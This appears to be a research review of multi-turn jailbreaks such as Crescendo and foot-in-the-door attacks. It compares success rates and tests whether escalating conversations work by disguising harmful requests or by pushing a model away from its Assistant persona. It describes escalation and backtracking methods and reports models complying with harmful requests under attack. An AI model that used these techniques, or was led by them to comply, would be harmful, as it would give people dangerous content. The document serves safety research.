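In manual tests of ten tasks on seven models of the time, with up to four attempts at each, Crescendo failed at only one task on one model. GPT-4 then played the attacker in conversations of up to ten turns, with ten conversations for each of 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On average, 56% of the conversations succeeded against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten conversations succeeded for 98% of tasks on GPT-4 and for every task on Gemini Pro. These last figures are higher largely because each task was tried ten times, and a task with a 56% chance of success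 per conversation would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten.

The successful attacks were often short. On another set of 15 tasks and five models, the automated attacker succeeded at least once on 72 of the 75 task-model combinations. In 41 of those 72, its quickest success took one or two turns. In 13 it took only one, so there was no escalation. These figures come from the best of ten runs, so a typical success took longer.

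### A foot in the door

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in human psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In one of Freedman and Fraser's classic 1966 experiments, 52.8% of people who had first carried out a small request agreed to a larger one, compared with 22% to 33% in three other groups (*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, 2025). *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), which describes a jailbreak named after the effect, cites another of the experiments, in which people who had displayed a small road-safety sign were more willing to put up a much larger one.

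Psychologists have proposed several reasons for this. People who have agreed once may feel an obligation or have become more interested in the subject. They also can no longer refuse on the grounds that they never do this kind of thing. The last reason is close to character inference because it involves using past behaviour as evidence of what someone is like.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested the effect on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help making regulated substances, either directly or after the model had answered an easier request of the same kind. Answering the easier request first raised average compliance from 47% to 83%. Each conversation followed a fixed plan, so the attacker could not learn from a refusal and try again. This is the best evidence that a smaller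 concession can itself make a larger one more likely.

The result doesn't show why this happens. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text that people tend to follow through on their commitments. If so, the model could be predicting a speaker who behaves consistently, as in the character-inference view. But it could also be continuing a pattern in which such questions get answered.

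### More turns also mean more attempts

When the target refuses, the automated version of Crescendo deletes the refused question from the target's conversation and tries a different one, up to ten times. This backtracking gives the attacker another attempt and keeps the target from seeing its own refusal. On the character-inference view, the deletion should help the attacker by itself, because a refusal is strong evidence that the Assistant is speaking. So even if an attack depended heavily on backtracking, that wouldn't prove that it worked by luck.

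Extra attempts can greatly increase an attack's success rate. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Plain repetition would probably achieve less than that because real requests differ in difficulty. Steering may have made up the difference, but the two success rates alone aren't enough to determine how much it contributed.

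Russinovich and colleagues made a more useful comparison with PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a single prompt in response to the target's replies. PAIR therefore has retries and feedback but no escalating conversation. With GPT-4 as the attacker for both methods, PAIR's average success rate was 40% on GPT-4, 16 points below Crescendo's, and 33% on Gemini Pro, 50 points below. But they ran PAIR with its default settings and did not match the number of messages each attack could send.

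They also varied the number of backtracks against GPT-4. Without any, the attack still produced one kind of political misinformation every time, but it struggled to produce an extremist manifesto. Allowing twenty turns instead of ten partly made up for the lost backtracks. Escalation alone was therefore enough for some tasks, but others also depended on retries.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, using a large and a small budget. The large budget let each attack follow its original design, with up to 50 messages to the target. The small budget allowed ten messages in total, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

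| Attack | GPT-4o, large budget | GPT-4o, small budget | GPT-5, large budget | GPT-5, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |

Crescendo's success rate did not fall on these two models, and on two Llama 3 models it changed by about three points at most. The success rates of attacks that restart or switch strategy after a failure fell far more. Foot-In-The-Door also appears robust, mainly because its own judge was lenient. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree that an attack had worked, Foot-In-The-Door succeeded 17.6% of the time on GPT-4o with the small budget, compared with 67.3% for Crescendo. On GPT-5, Crescendo's success rate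 was 18.3%.

These figures show that Crescendo doesn't need many retries, but not that it can work without any. They also set an upper limit on what escalation contributes, since some of the requests might have succeeded in a single message, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. To isolate escalation, a researcher could give two attackers the same number of messages and have one send them as separate prompts and the other send them in one conversation without backtracking.

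When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between the attacks, how an attack wrote its messages mattered most. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the target's last reply, and replacing Crescendo's message writer with one from another attack lowered its success considerably. This suggests that the target's replies are useful to the attacker, although the message writers also differed in other ways. Better use of retries also helped. A version of Crescendo that borrowed X-Teaming's methods for revising messages and deciding when to restart beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models.

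### Removing the early turns

If the early turns change the character the model infers, an attack should succeed less often without them. Russinovich and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B with a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The attack had three turns: a question about swearing in general, a question about the particular word, and the request, which referred to the word only as "it". They estimated success from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure".

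| Conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Second question alone | 36.2% |
| Second question after the first | 99.99% |
| Request after the second question only | 17.3% |
| Request after both questions | 99.9% |
| Request after both questions, but naming the word | under 1% |

Removing the first question lowered the log odds of success on the final request by about 8.5. But the question and its answer were both harmless, so neither should have been strong evidence of a badly behaved speaker. Naming the word in the final request lowered the log odds even more, by at least 11.5. The model had the same first two turns from which to infer the speaker's character whether or not the request named the word, and a character who complies with everything would have answered either way. So the wording of the final request mattered at least as much as the build-up, which is a problem for a simple version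 of character inference.

Russinovich and colleagues also took the model's last reply before the request and added it to the conversation one sentence at a time. Success generally rose with each sentence, though it fell when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. Removing the most influential sentence didn't prevent the rise, so no single sentence was responsible. This looks like accumulating evidence, but they didn't test the same sentences in a message from the user, so the result can't show whether it mattered that the model had written them. It also comes from a single example on a model now several generations old.

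Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed early turns from many more attacks. They took successful attacks of up to five turns from X-Teaming and TROJail, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. They sent only the attacker's last few messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the original level of success. The last message alone was enough for about 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn attacks and 64% of TROJail's.

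In those cases, the first turn did not make the model more willing, although it may have helped the attacker work out what to ask next. But the method probably makes early turns look less necessary than they are. Replies vary randomly, and Wei and colleagues counted the shortest version that worked, so one lucky reply to a short version would count as proof that the other turns were unnecessary. They acknowledge that repeating the tests would give more reliable estimates. They also did not test Crescendo, whose messages often make little sense without the replies they refer to.

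Some of a multi-turn jailbreak's effectiveness may come from the attacker's messages rather than the model's replies. *M2S* (2025) describes methods for rewriting a multi-turn jailbreak as a single prompt. On many models, the single prompts matched or beat the original conversations. They keep the attacker's series of requests but omit the model's actual replies, so they should have done worse if the model's earlier compliance were essential.

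Spreading a fixed request over several turns, without escalating it, makes little difference to its success rate on average. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent each one both whole and in pieces. The requests succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent whole and 24.1% when sent in pieces. The effect varied widely between models. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 42% worked only in pieces and 8% only whole. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked in pieces also worked whole. Gibbs and colleagues say they couldn't run this comparison on Crescendo because its requests don't fit naturally into a single prompt.

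### Turns are not interchangeable

In a many-shot prompt, researchers can shuffle the examples and add more of the same kind, so it makes sense to plot success against the number of examples. But in Crescendo, the attacker asks for something different in the tenth turn than in the first, and refers to what came just before. Plotting success against the number of turns therefore mixes the effects of a longer conversation and a changing request. None of these studies reports a power law in the number of turns, and the explanations of the many-shot curve give no reason to expect one.

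A single earlier turn can even push compliance in opposite directions in different models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 60 requests for a negative verdict about a real institution. Each model received the request directly, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, or after refusing a more extreme version of it. Making a large request first and then retreating to a smaller one is a human persuasion technique known as "door-in-the-face". These are the compliance rates for four of the models:

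| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by about 18 points overall. So an earlier exchange does not by itself make a model more compliant, and the gain that Meincke and colleagues found probably depended on what the model had agreed to. The requests also differed, since Jordan asked for opinions rather than dangerous instructions. A decrease fits character inference, because a helpful answer to an ordinary question is typical of the Assistant. The size of the decrease is harder to explain, since a character who complies with everything would have answered that question too.

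The refusals are a more serious difficulty. If a refusal is strong evidence that the speaker is the Assistant, it should always make the next request less likely to succeed. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did become less compliant after refusing, but Opus 5 and three other Claude models became more compliant. Even a refusal on an unrelated topic raised Opus 5's compliance by 17 points. Jordan suggests that refusing something extreme may make a modest request look reasonable by comparison, which has more to do with the request than with the speaker. Compliance did not rise for requests that the models had refused in public safety tests, most of which asked for usable content such as instructions or code. Opus 5 complied with these requests 13 points less often after refusing a larger one.

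### Gradual or abrupt?

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) studied how Crescendo conversations develop. They ran 7,525 attacks on four open models, allowing up to eight turns and two backtracks per attack, and 69.6% succeeded. They represented each message's words or meaning as a list of numbers, so that each conversation traced a path, and trained classifiers to predict success from the path's shape.

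Nearly all of the classifiers' score of 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, came from conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The first two turns alone gave 0.61, so a weak sign of the outcome appears early. Some of it may reflect the difficulty of the request or differences between the four target models rather than a change in the target.

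In the reported counts, about 61% of the attacks succeeded within five turns, and 22% of those still running at the sixth succeeded by the eighth. The success rate was therefore roughly 17% per turn over the first five turns and 8% per turn over the next three. Repeated attempts would produce this decline if some requests were much harder than others, because the easy ones would succeed first. If each turn made the model steadily more compliant, we might expect later turns to succeed more often. However, because the harder requests are left for the later turns, the decline could hide a real effect of escalation on each request.

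The shapes of the paths don't show whether the change was gradual or abrupt. Long, steady movements in one direction helped prediction, and Ozmen and Majumdar interpret these as the target gradually conceding. Unusual values concentrated at particular turns also helped, and they interpret these as sharp shifts. They also left the backtracked exchanges out of the paths, so a conversation with several refusals could look like smooth progress. Because Crescendo's attacker escalates in small steps by design, a gradual path may reflect only what the attacker was doing.

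The paths describe the text of the conversation, not the target's internal state or how likely it is to comply. To measure that likelihood, a researcher could copy the conversation after each turn, add the same harmful request to every copy, and record the probability that the model complies. Because the request is always the same, any change in that probability would have to come from the conversation before it.

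## A harmless-looking request or a different speaker?

That test would show whether a conversation had made the model more likely to comply, but not why. The model might now be predicting a speaker other than the Assistant. Or the Assistant might still be speaking, with its character unchanged, and answer because it no longer recognizes the request as harmful. This second explanation is the main alternative to character inference for Crescendo, in which the attacker rarely states the goal and surrounds each request with innocent conversation.

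A simple formula shows why the model's replies alone can't settle the question. Let c be the probability the model gives to a character who complies with everything, and h the probability that it treats the request as harmful. If only the Assistant refuses, and only when a request registers as harmful, then

P(refusal) = (1 − c) × h

With c at 0.001 and h at 0.99, the model refuses 98.9% of the time. The formula assumes that the judgement of harm doesn't depend on the character. An attacker can halve that refusal rate either by lowering h to about 0.5 or by raising c to about 0.5, and the transcripts would look the same. Researchers have to measure something inside the model to tell the two apart.

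The misjudged-request explanation works poorly for many-shot jailbreaking. The final request is just as blatant after 256 examples as after none, and in the insult test the questions were already harmless. The explanation fits Crescendo much better. For instance, the attack that Russinovich and colleagues tried on Llama 2 almost never worked if the final request named the swear word, as we would expect if the attack relied on the request looking innocent.

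### One answer, read with more or less of its history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something close to h in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of it that other researchers had hardened with "circuit breakers". This defence fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones, which disrupts the reply. The hardened model produced gibberish when asked outright for a blog post promoting self-harm.

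Crescendo often got past this defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks per attack. Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model, compared with 64.2% against the unhardened one. The effect varied by goal. Success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a petrol-bomb manual but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions on converting a firearm. In the original work on circuit breakers, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average, but that figure comes from a different study, and Crescendo had many more chances to retry.

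The automated judge sometimes classified an attack's success differently from the researchers, so they carried out five attacks by hand for closer study. They also trained a probe for each model. They recorded the activations at every answer token in 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless question-and-answer pairs, then trained a small neural network to tell which set a token came from. On tokens held back from training, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

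They then fed the final answer of each attack back into the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The first input contained only the last user message and the answer, the next contained the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. The answer stayed the same, so any change in how the model processed it had to come from the earlier text.

As Bullwinkel and colleagues restored more turns, the probe tended to class a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful. The share usually fell sharply from one turn to two. The firearm conversation was the exception, perhaps because it was unlike the harmful examples in the probe's training data. With the full conversation restored, the answers looked more like the harmless training examples than the harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a blunt statement of the goal raised the harmful share considerably.

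Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message in a Crescendo attack is explicitly harmful, so the model's activations stay in a "benign" region and it keeps complying. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything needed for a harmful answer, but the answer still doesn't register as harmful. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer a different character. A character who complies with everything might well give the same answer, but that wouldn't explain why the answer registers as harmless.

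However, all five conversations had already got past the circuit breakers, which would probably have disrupted any answer that registered as harmful. By studying only successful attacks, the researchers in effect selected answers that registered as harmless in the hardened model. The original model, which had no circuit breakers, showed the same trend, but it was tested on the same five conversations. We would also need to see failed attacks to know whether a low harm score makes an attack succeed.

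Another problem is that the probe was trained only on single exchanges, and its score dropped sharply just where the input stopped being a single exchange. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up some other difference between its training data and a Crescendo conversation. A useful control would place the same harmful answers after several turns about an unrelated, harmless subject. If the score dropped there too, the cause would be the presence of earlier turns rather than how Crescendo uses them.

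The probe also measured harmfulness, not character, so the model's estimate of the speaker could have been shifting at the same time. The probe may have picked up character a little, since the harmful training answers all came from an assistant that complied with harmful requests. But in that case, growing evidence of such an assistant should have raised the score, and the score fell. The result, though limited, therefore favours the explanation that the model misjudged the request.

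### Whether it matters who wrote the earlier replies

If a model infers its character from the conversation, its earlier replies should count for more because it wrote them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested something close to this by pasting the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message without the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turns.

This made almost no difference. The probe's scores were nearly identical, and four of the five merged prompts still drew a harmful answer from the hardened model. (Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the replies.)

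If the model were updating on what the Assistant had said, the same sentences should have counted for much less in the user's message, where they are weak evidence about the Assistant because a user can paste in anything. The scores hardly moved, which suggests that the content of the replies mattered regardless of who wrote them. The experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Vaid support the same conclusion, since bad behaviour attributed to the model itself had no extra influence in them.

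But merging the conversation may not hide who spoke. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to detect which role a model assigns to each piece of text, such as user, assistant or tool. They put identical web text inside each kind of role marker, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The assistant's text scored 96% as assistant with the correct markers and 92% with no markers. When the entire conversation was inside user markers, the assistant's text still scored 92% as assistant and 1% as user. In a larger test on four models, assistant text inside markers for tool output scored 85% to 98% as assistant.

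If Llama 3 also recognises the assistant by its writing style, the merged prompt kept most of the evidence about the speaker, and character inference would predict the near-identical scores. But the probes covered different models, and the markers clearly matter in some cases, as in the many-shot defence that Ackerman and Panickssery tested. A better merging test would change the writing style as well as the markers, for instance by rewriting the earlier replies as a third person's notes with the same information.

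In their other test, Bullwinkel and colleagues left the conversation in its normal form but prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In some conversations, including one about making an illegal drug, the harmful share rose, so the earlier replies had been making the answer look more harmless. It changed much less in others, where Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the user's messages were the main influence. We can't learn much about character from either result, because hiding a reply removes both its information about the subject and its evidence about the speaker.

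Studies of ordinary conversations have the same limitation, but they suggest how much a model's own words usually matter. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced all the models' earlier replies in real chats with a placeholder. The next answers were about as relevant and only modestly worse. They also found cases where a model relied too heavily on its earlier replies. When asked to switch to a different method of visualising data, one model carried over a setting from its earlier code and introduced a bug.

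Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did something similar with tasks that a user reveals bit by bit. Across 2,973 conversations, replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of conversations, replacements as long as the original replies had almost the same effect as the short ones (0.068 and 0.069), so the shorter context wasn't the cause. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one of them improved the result. None of these tasks involved a harmful request, but a few particular replies may likewise account for most of the effect of a Crescendo attack, in which case an average over all the replies would understate their importance.

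### Why a compliant opening might matter

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect the model's own words to affect how it continues. They discuss near-gibberish jailbreak strings, which researchers often find by searching for text that makes the reply open with a phrase like "Sure, here's". Marks and colleagues argue that once a reply has begun this way, the model infers that the Assistant is most likely complying and continues accordingly.

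A similar process could operate between turns, with each concession making the next more likely. But the argument is about the rest of a single reply, and the early replies in a Crescendo attack answer harmless questions, so they give little evidence of a compliant character. Only the later replies, which begin to concede something the Assistant would normally withhold, could make such a character much more likely. Character inference therefore doesn't easily explain why the harm score usually fell so sharply with a single added turn, unless that turn already contained a concession.

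### Speaker labels in many-shot prompts

The label changes that Anil and colleagues tried in 2024 are a more direct test. On the insult questions, they swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes altered the intercept but not the exponent, and they seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered prompts in these formats.

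This is consistent with character inference. Insults from "Answer" shouldn't be evidence about the Assistant, but in all three versions the label that introduced the insults also introduced the reply the model was about to write. The examples were therefore always evidence about the next speaker. The change in intercept also fits. Post-training teaches the model that a speaker labelled as the assistant is polite, and the model might expect good behaviour less strongly from a speaker with another label. Each insult could still count for as much, which would leave the exponent unchanged.

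Anil and colleagues' explanation, that the safety training didn't cover the new formats, predicts the same thing. A constant exponent could also just mean that the model learned the style of the insults at the same rate under any label. To separate the speaker from the pattern, a researcher could have one character give all the insults and then ask a different one for the reply. If the model is inferring a character, the second character should be noticeably more polite, whereas a model that only continues the pattern would keep insulting the user.

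Anil and colleagues studied how the model came to treat unfamiliar labels like the real ones. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to compute a direction in its activations from the user label to the assistant label. They then renamed the speakers in other conversations, using pairs such as "banana" and "orange" or "bob" and "helen", and measured how well the activations at each new label matched its speaker's role. When a conversation opened with the assistant's message, which a model doesn't normally see, the activations at each label matched the opposite role at first and the correct one later.

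So the model inferred from the text which speaker was the assistant, as Ye and colleagues found in newer models. This makes forged examples more dangerous, because an attacker doesn't need the real markers to make a model treat invented lines as the assistant's. It also shows that a model can gradually infer something about a speaker from context. But a role is much less than a character, since knowing that "orange" answers the questions doesn't reveal whether "orange" is kind or cruel.

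### Signs that the harm still registers

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) challenge the misjudged-request explanation most directly in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured how well a single direction in the activations separated harmful conversations from harmless ones at the last token of the user's message, before the model replied. They built the directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, matched by topic to largely cancel out the effect of subject, and tested them on different requests.

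The separation improved as the conversations went on, most clearly for the Crescendo and ActorAttack attacks. It was best when the model saw the full conversation, and it generally weakened when Husieva and Alvarez removed the history or merged it into one user message. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, but both results could be true because one study measured the user's message and the other the model's answer. A request might register as harmful while the answer to it does not. Better separation also means only that the two kinds of conversation become easier to tell apart, not that the model increasingly treats the request as something to refuse. Separation would improve anyway if the attacker's later messages were more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest.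 The improvement was clearest for a direction built by comparing the last turns of attacks with those of ordinary conversations, and that direction might partly detect the attacker's style. Husieva and Alvarez also didn't alter the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so their evidence is correlational.

If the model still registers the harm, something must be stopping it from refusing. Registering harm and refusing appear to be partly separate processes. According to *HARC* (2026), the directions for the two diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and where they are nearly perpendicular, an input can activate one without the other. The paper proposes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving the signal of harm in place. A change of character could cause this, because a character who complies with everything can recognise a harmful request and answer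 it anyway. But anything else that blocked refusal would produce the same combination, so finding it would not prove that the speaker had changed.

### Measuring harm and character together

To decide between the explanations, a researcher would need to track both quantities through the same conversations. The experiment could use an open model, a large set of successful and failed Crescendo attacks, and harmless conversations of the same length on the same subjects. The researcher would extend the copying test proposed for Crescendo by recording three things after each turn: the probability of compliance, how harmful the model represents the added request to be, and how close the model is to its usual Assistant persona. Researchers already have directions that measure closeness to this persona. The probes would have to be trained on conversations of many lengths to avoid the weakness in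 the 2025 study.

| Explanation | Harm score of the request | Closeness to the Assistant | What should restore refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks harmless | Falls | Stays the same | Raising the harm score |
| A different speaker | Stays high | Falls | Steering back towards the Assistant |
| Refusal fails for some other reason | Stays high | Stays the same | Probably neither |

The last column matters most because two scores can move together without either causing the model to comply. Both scores could also fall, in which case steering each one separately would show how much it contributed to compliance.

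The researcher could run part of the experiment without access to activations by adding the request in two versions, one in the attacker's indirect wording and one that states the goal bluntly. If the conversation had only made the indirect version look innocent, the model should still refuse the blunt one. If the speaker had changed, the model should become more willing to answer both.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Zhong and Li (2026) probably came closest in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, where they studied character and refusal together, but not in conversations. They computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing prompts that told the model to be compliant with prompts that told it the opposite. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction cut its refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97% to 2%. Much of this drop reflected damage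 rather than compliance, since 56% of the replies were incoherent or otherwise broken and only 42% were intact replies that did not refuse.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore the refusals. Adding a refusal direction in an early layer failed, but adding it in late layers partly worked. Removing the persona direction in the same layer where they had added it brought refusals back to 97%, though this largely just undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later still brought them back to 86%, while removing a random direction had no effect. They infer that the compliant persona stops the model from expressing a refusal without stopping the computation that leads to one. If so, a change of character could cause compliance even when the model represents the request as harmful.

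The steering was artificial, though, and each request stood alone, so the experiment can't show that an escalating conversation pushes a model in the same direction. The compliant persona's direction was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, which *The Assistant Axis* uses to measure how close a model is to its usual persona. A model could therefore become much more compliant without appearing to move away from the Assistant, and an experiment that tracked only one of the two directions during an attack might miss the change.

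## Drift away from the Assistant in long conversations

Researchers can now use an open model's activations to track which character it is playing at each turn. Some conversations move a model away from the Assistant, but it is less clear that the movement is gradual, as the word "drift" suggests.

### A direction for each trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one character trait, such as sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes the usual method, which uses the same kind of subtraction as the steering directions discussed earlier, but applies it to whole answers. The model writes answers under two kinds of instruction, one telling it to flatter the user and one telling it not to. The researcher averages the activations over all the tokens in each set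 of answers, then subtracts the second average from the first. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this process can run automatically from just a written description of the trait. The projection of the model's activations onto the vector, meaning how far they extend in that direction, gives a running measure of the trait.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that persona vectors shift together during fine-tuning and are not perpendicular. This mildly supports character inference, which requires traits to occur together. But a rise along the sycophancy vector could also partly reflect some other trait, so any single vector is a poor measure of character as a whole.

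### From 275 roles to one axis

For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader measure in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked in three steps:

1. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under every instruction. That made 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another model judged how fully each answer took on the role. For the answers that did so, they averaged the activations in a middle layer, which gave a vector for the role.
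3. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most.

In all three models, the first of these directions ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. It ordered the roles almost identically in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default answers lay almost at the consultant end of this direction, but far from the ends of the other major directions. So the models represent these roles as differing mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

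Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, because the first component might mean something else in another model:

Assistant Axis = average of default answers − average of fully role-played answers

A high projection onto this axis means the model's state resembles its usual one. When steered away from the Assistant, the models more often claimed to be someone else. For example, Qwen, told to act as a debugger, claimed to have a human name and a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

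That prose makes it less clear what the axis measures. *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that the model may distinguish the Assistant from a role-played persona partly through the same mechanisms that distinguish the Assistant from a story. A low projection could therefore reflect literary writing rather than a less helpful or less harmless speaker.

### The axis before post-training

If the persona selection model is right, something like the axis should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues found that the role vectors in the base version of Gemma were nearly identical to those in the finished model, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model was reading answers the finished model had written, and identical text should produce similar activations.

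Their steering test is better evidence. They took the axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. These base models therefore already have a direction that separates human characters like the Assistant from other speakers, and they could use it to infer who is talking. The test doesn't show whether a conversation moves a finished model along that direction.

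### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Another model played the user, with a short backstory and a topic. The model under test had no system prompt. For each subject they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. After each turn they averaged the tested model's activations over its reply and projected the average onto the axis.

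The models stayed close to the Assistant throughout the coding conversations and for most of the writing ones. Gemma moved somewhat when users asked it to write in a particular creative voice. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models ended up much further away, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest in conversations about whether AI has experiences of its own.

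The drift evidently depended on what the user said. Messages that asked for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the models near the Assistant, while messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the models to describe their inner lives moved them away. No one was attacking the models in these conversations, and length can't explain the drift, since the coding conversations could run just as long.

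However, the averages do not show how gradually a typical conversation moved, because sudden shifts at different turns in different conversations would also average out to a smooth decline. Some conversations about therapy and philosophy also started lower on a closely related measure, so part of the gap between subjects was there from the beginning.

### The latest message or the build-up?

The closest thing to a test of gradual updating comes from Lu and colleagues, who converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They used the embedding of each message to predict where on the axis the model's next reply would fall and how far that was from its previous reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply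 (R² of 0.10). They conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

If each message simply added its own push, the latest message should have predicted the change in position better than the position itself, the reverse of the actual result. If the pushes were equally variable, uncorrelated and fully detectable from the messages, the latest message at the tenth turn would account for all of the variation in the change but only a tenth of the variation in position, because each of the nine earlier messages would have contributed as much. The actual figures differ greatly from these, which counts against the simplest kind of accumulation.

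They fit a model with no memory better, but only if we assume that the effects of successive messages are correlated. If only the latest message mattered and successive messages were unrelated, R² for the change should be half of R² for position, or about 0.27 to 0.39. It falls to roughly 0.1 if the correlation is about one half, which is quite plausible, since people usually stay on a subject.

However, the same continuity weakens the conclusion that history hardly matters. Lu and colleagues note that each user message depends on the conversation before it. For example, "you're still hedging" contains information about the model's earlier replies. If a model drifted slowly and the user's tone drifted with it, the latest message would predict the model's position well even if it caused little of the drift. Average positions also differed by topic, so a message's embedding could predict position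 fairly well just by distinguishing a coding question from a confession.

The predictions also used only the user's messages, not the model's own replies, which should matter most on the character-inference view. If those replies were causing the change, it would be hard to predict from the user's messages.

Position is also hard to treat as a belief because different characters can give similar answers. A compliant character and the ordinary Assistant would both answer a question about sorting a list in much the same way, so activations during that answer may look Assistant-like whichever character the model has inferred. A return towards the Assistant therefore need not mean that the earlier evidence has lost its effect. One case study suggests this. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen moved far from the Assistant. After a run of ordinary requests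 for explanations, its position was back in the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it now refused the next one in half of repeated attempts. The harmless turns had restored much of the Assistant's behaviour, but Qwen's position on the axis had recovered more fully than its refusals.

A researcher could separate the effect of the conversation history from that of the latest message by placing the same message after many different conversations. If only the latest message matters, the model's position should be about the same each time. A researcher could also use the existing data to test whether adding the model's previous position as a predictor improves accuracy, and by how much.

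### Does distance from the Assistant predict harm?

Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they told the model to play one of the 275 roles and asked it an unrelated question. In the second, they asked it a harmful question. They used 2,750 first turns and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models gave harmful answers more often when their first answer was further from the Assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

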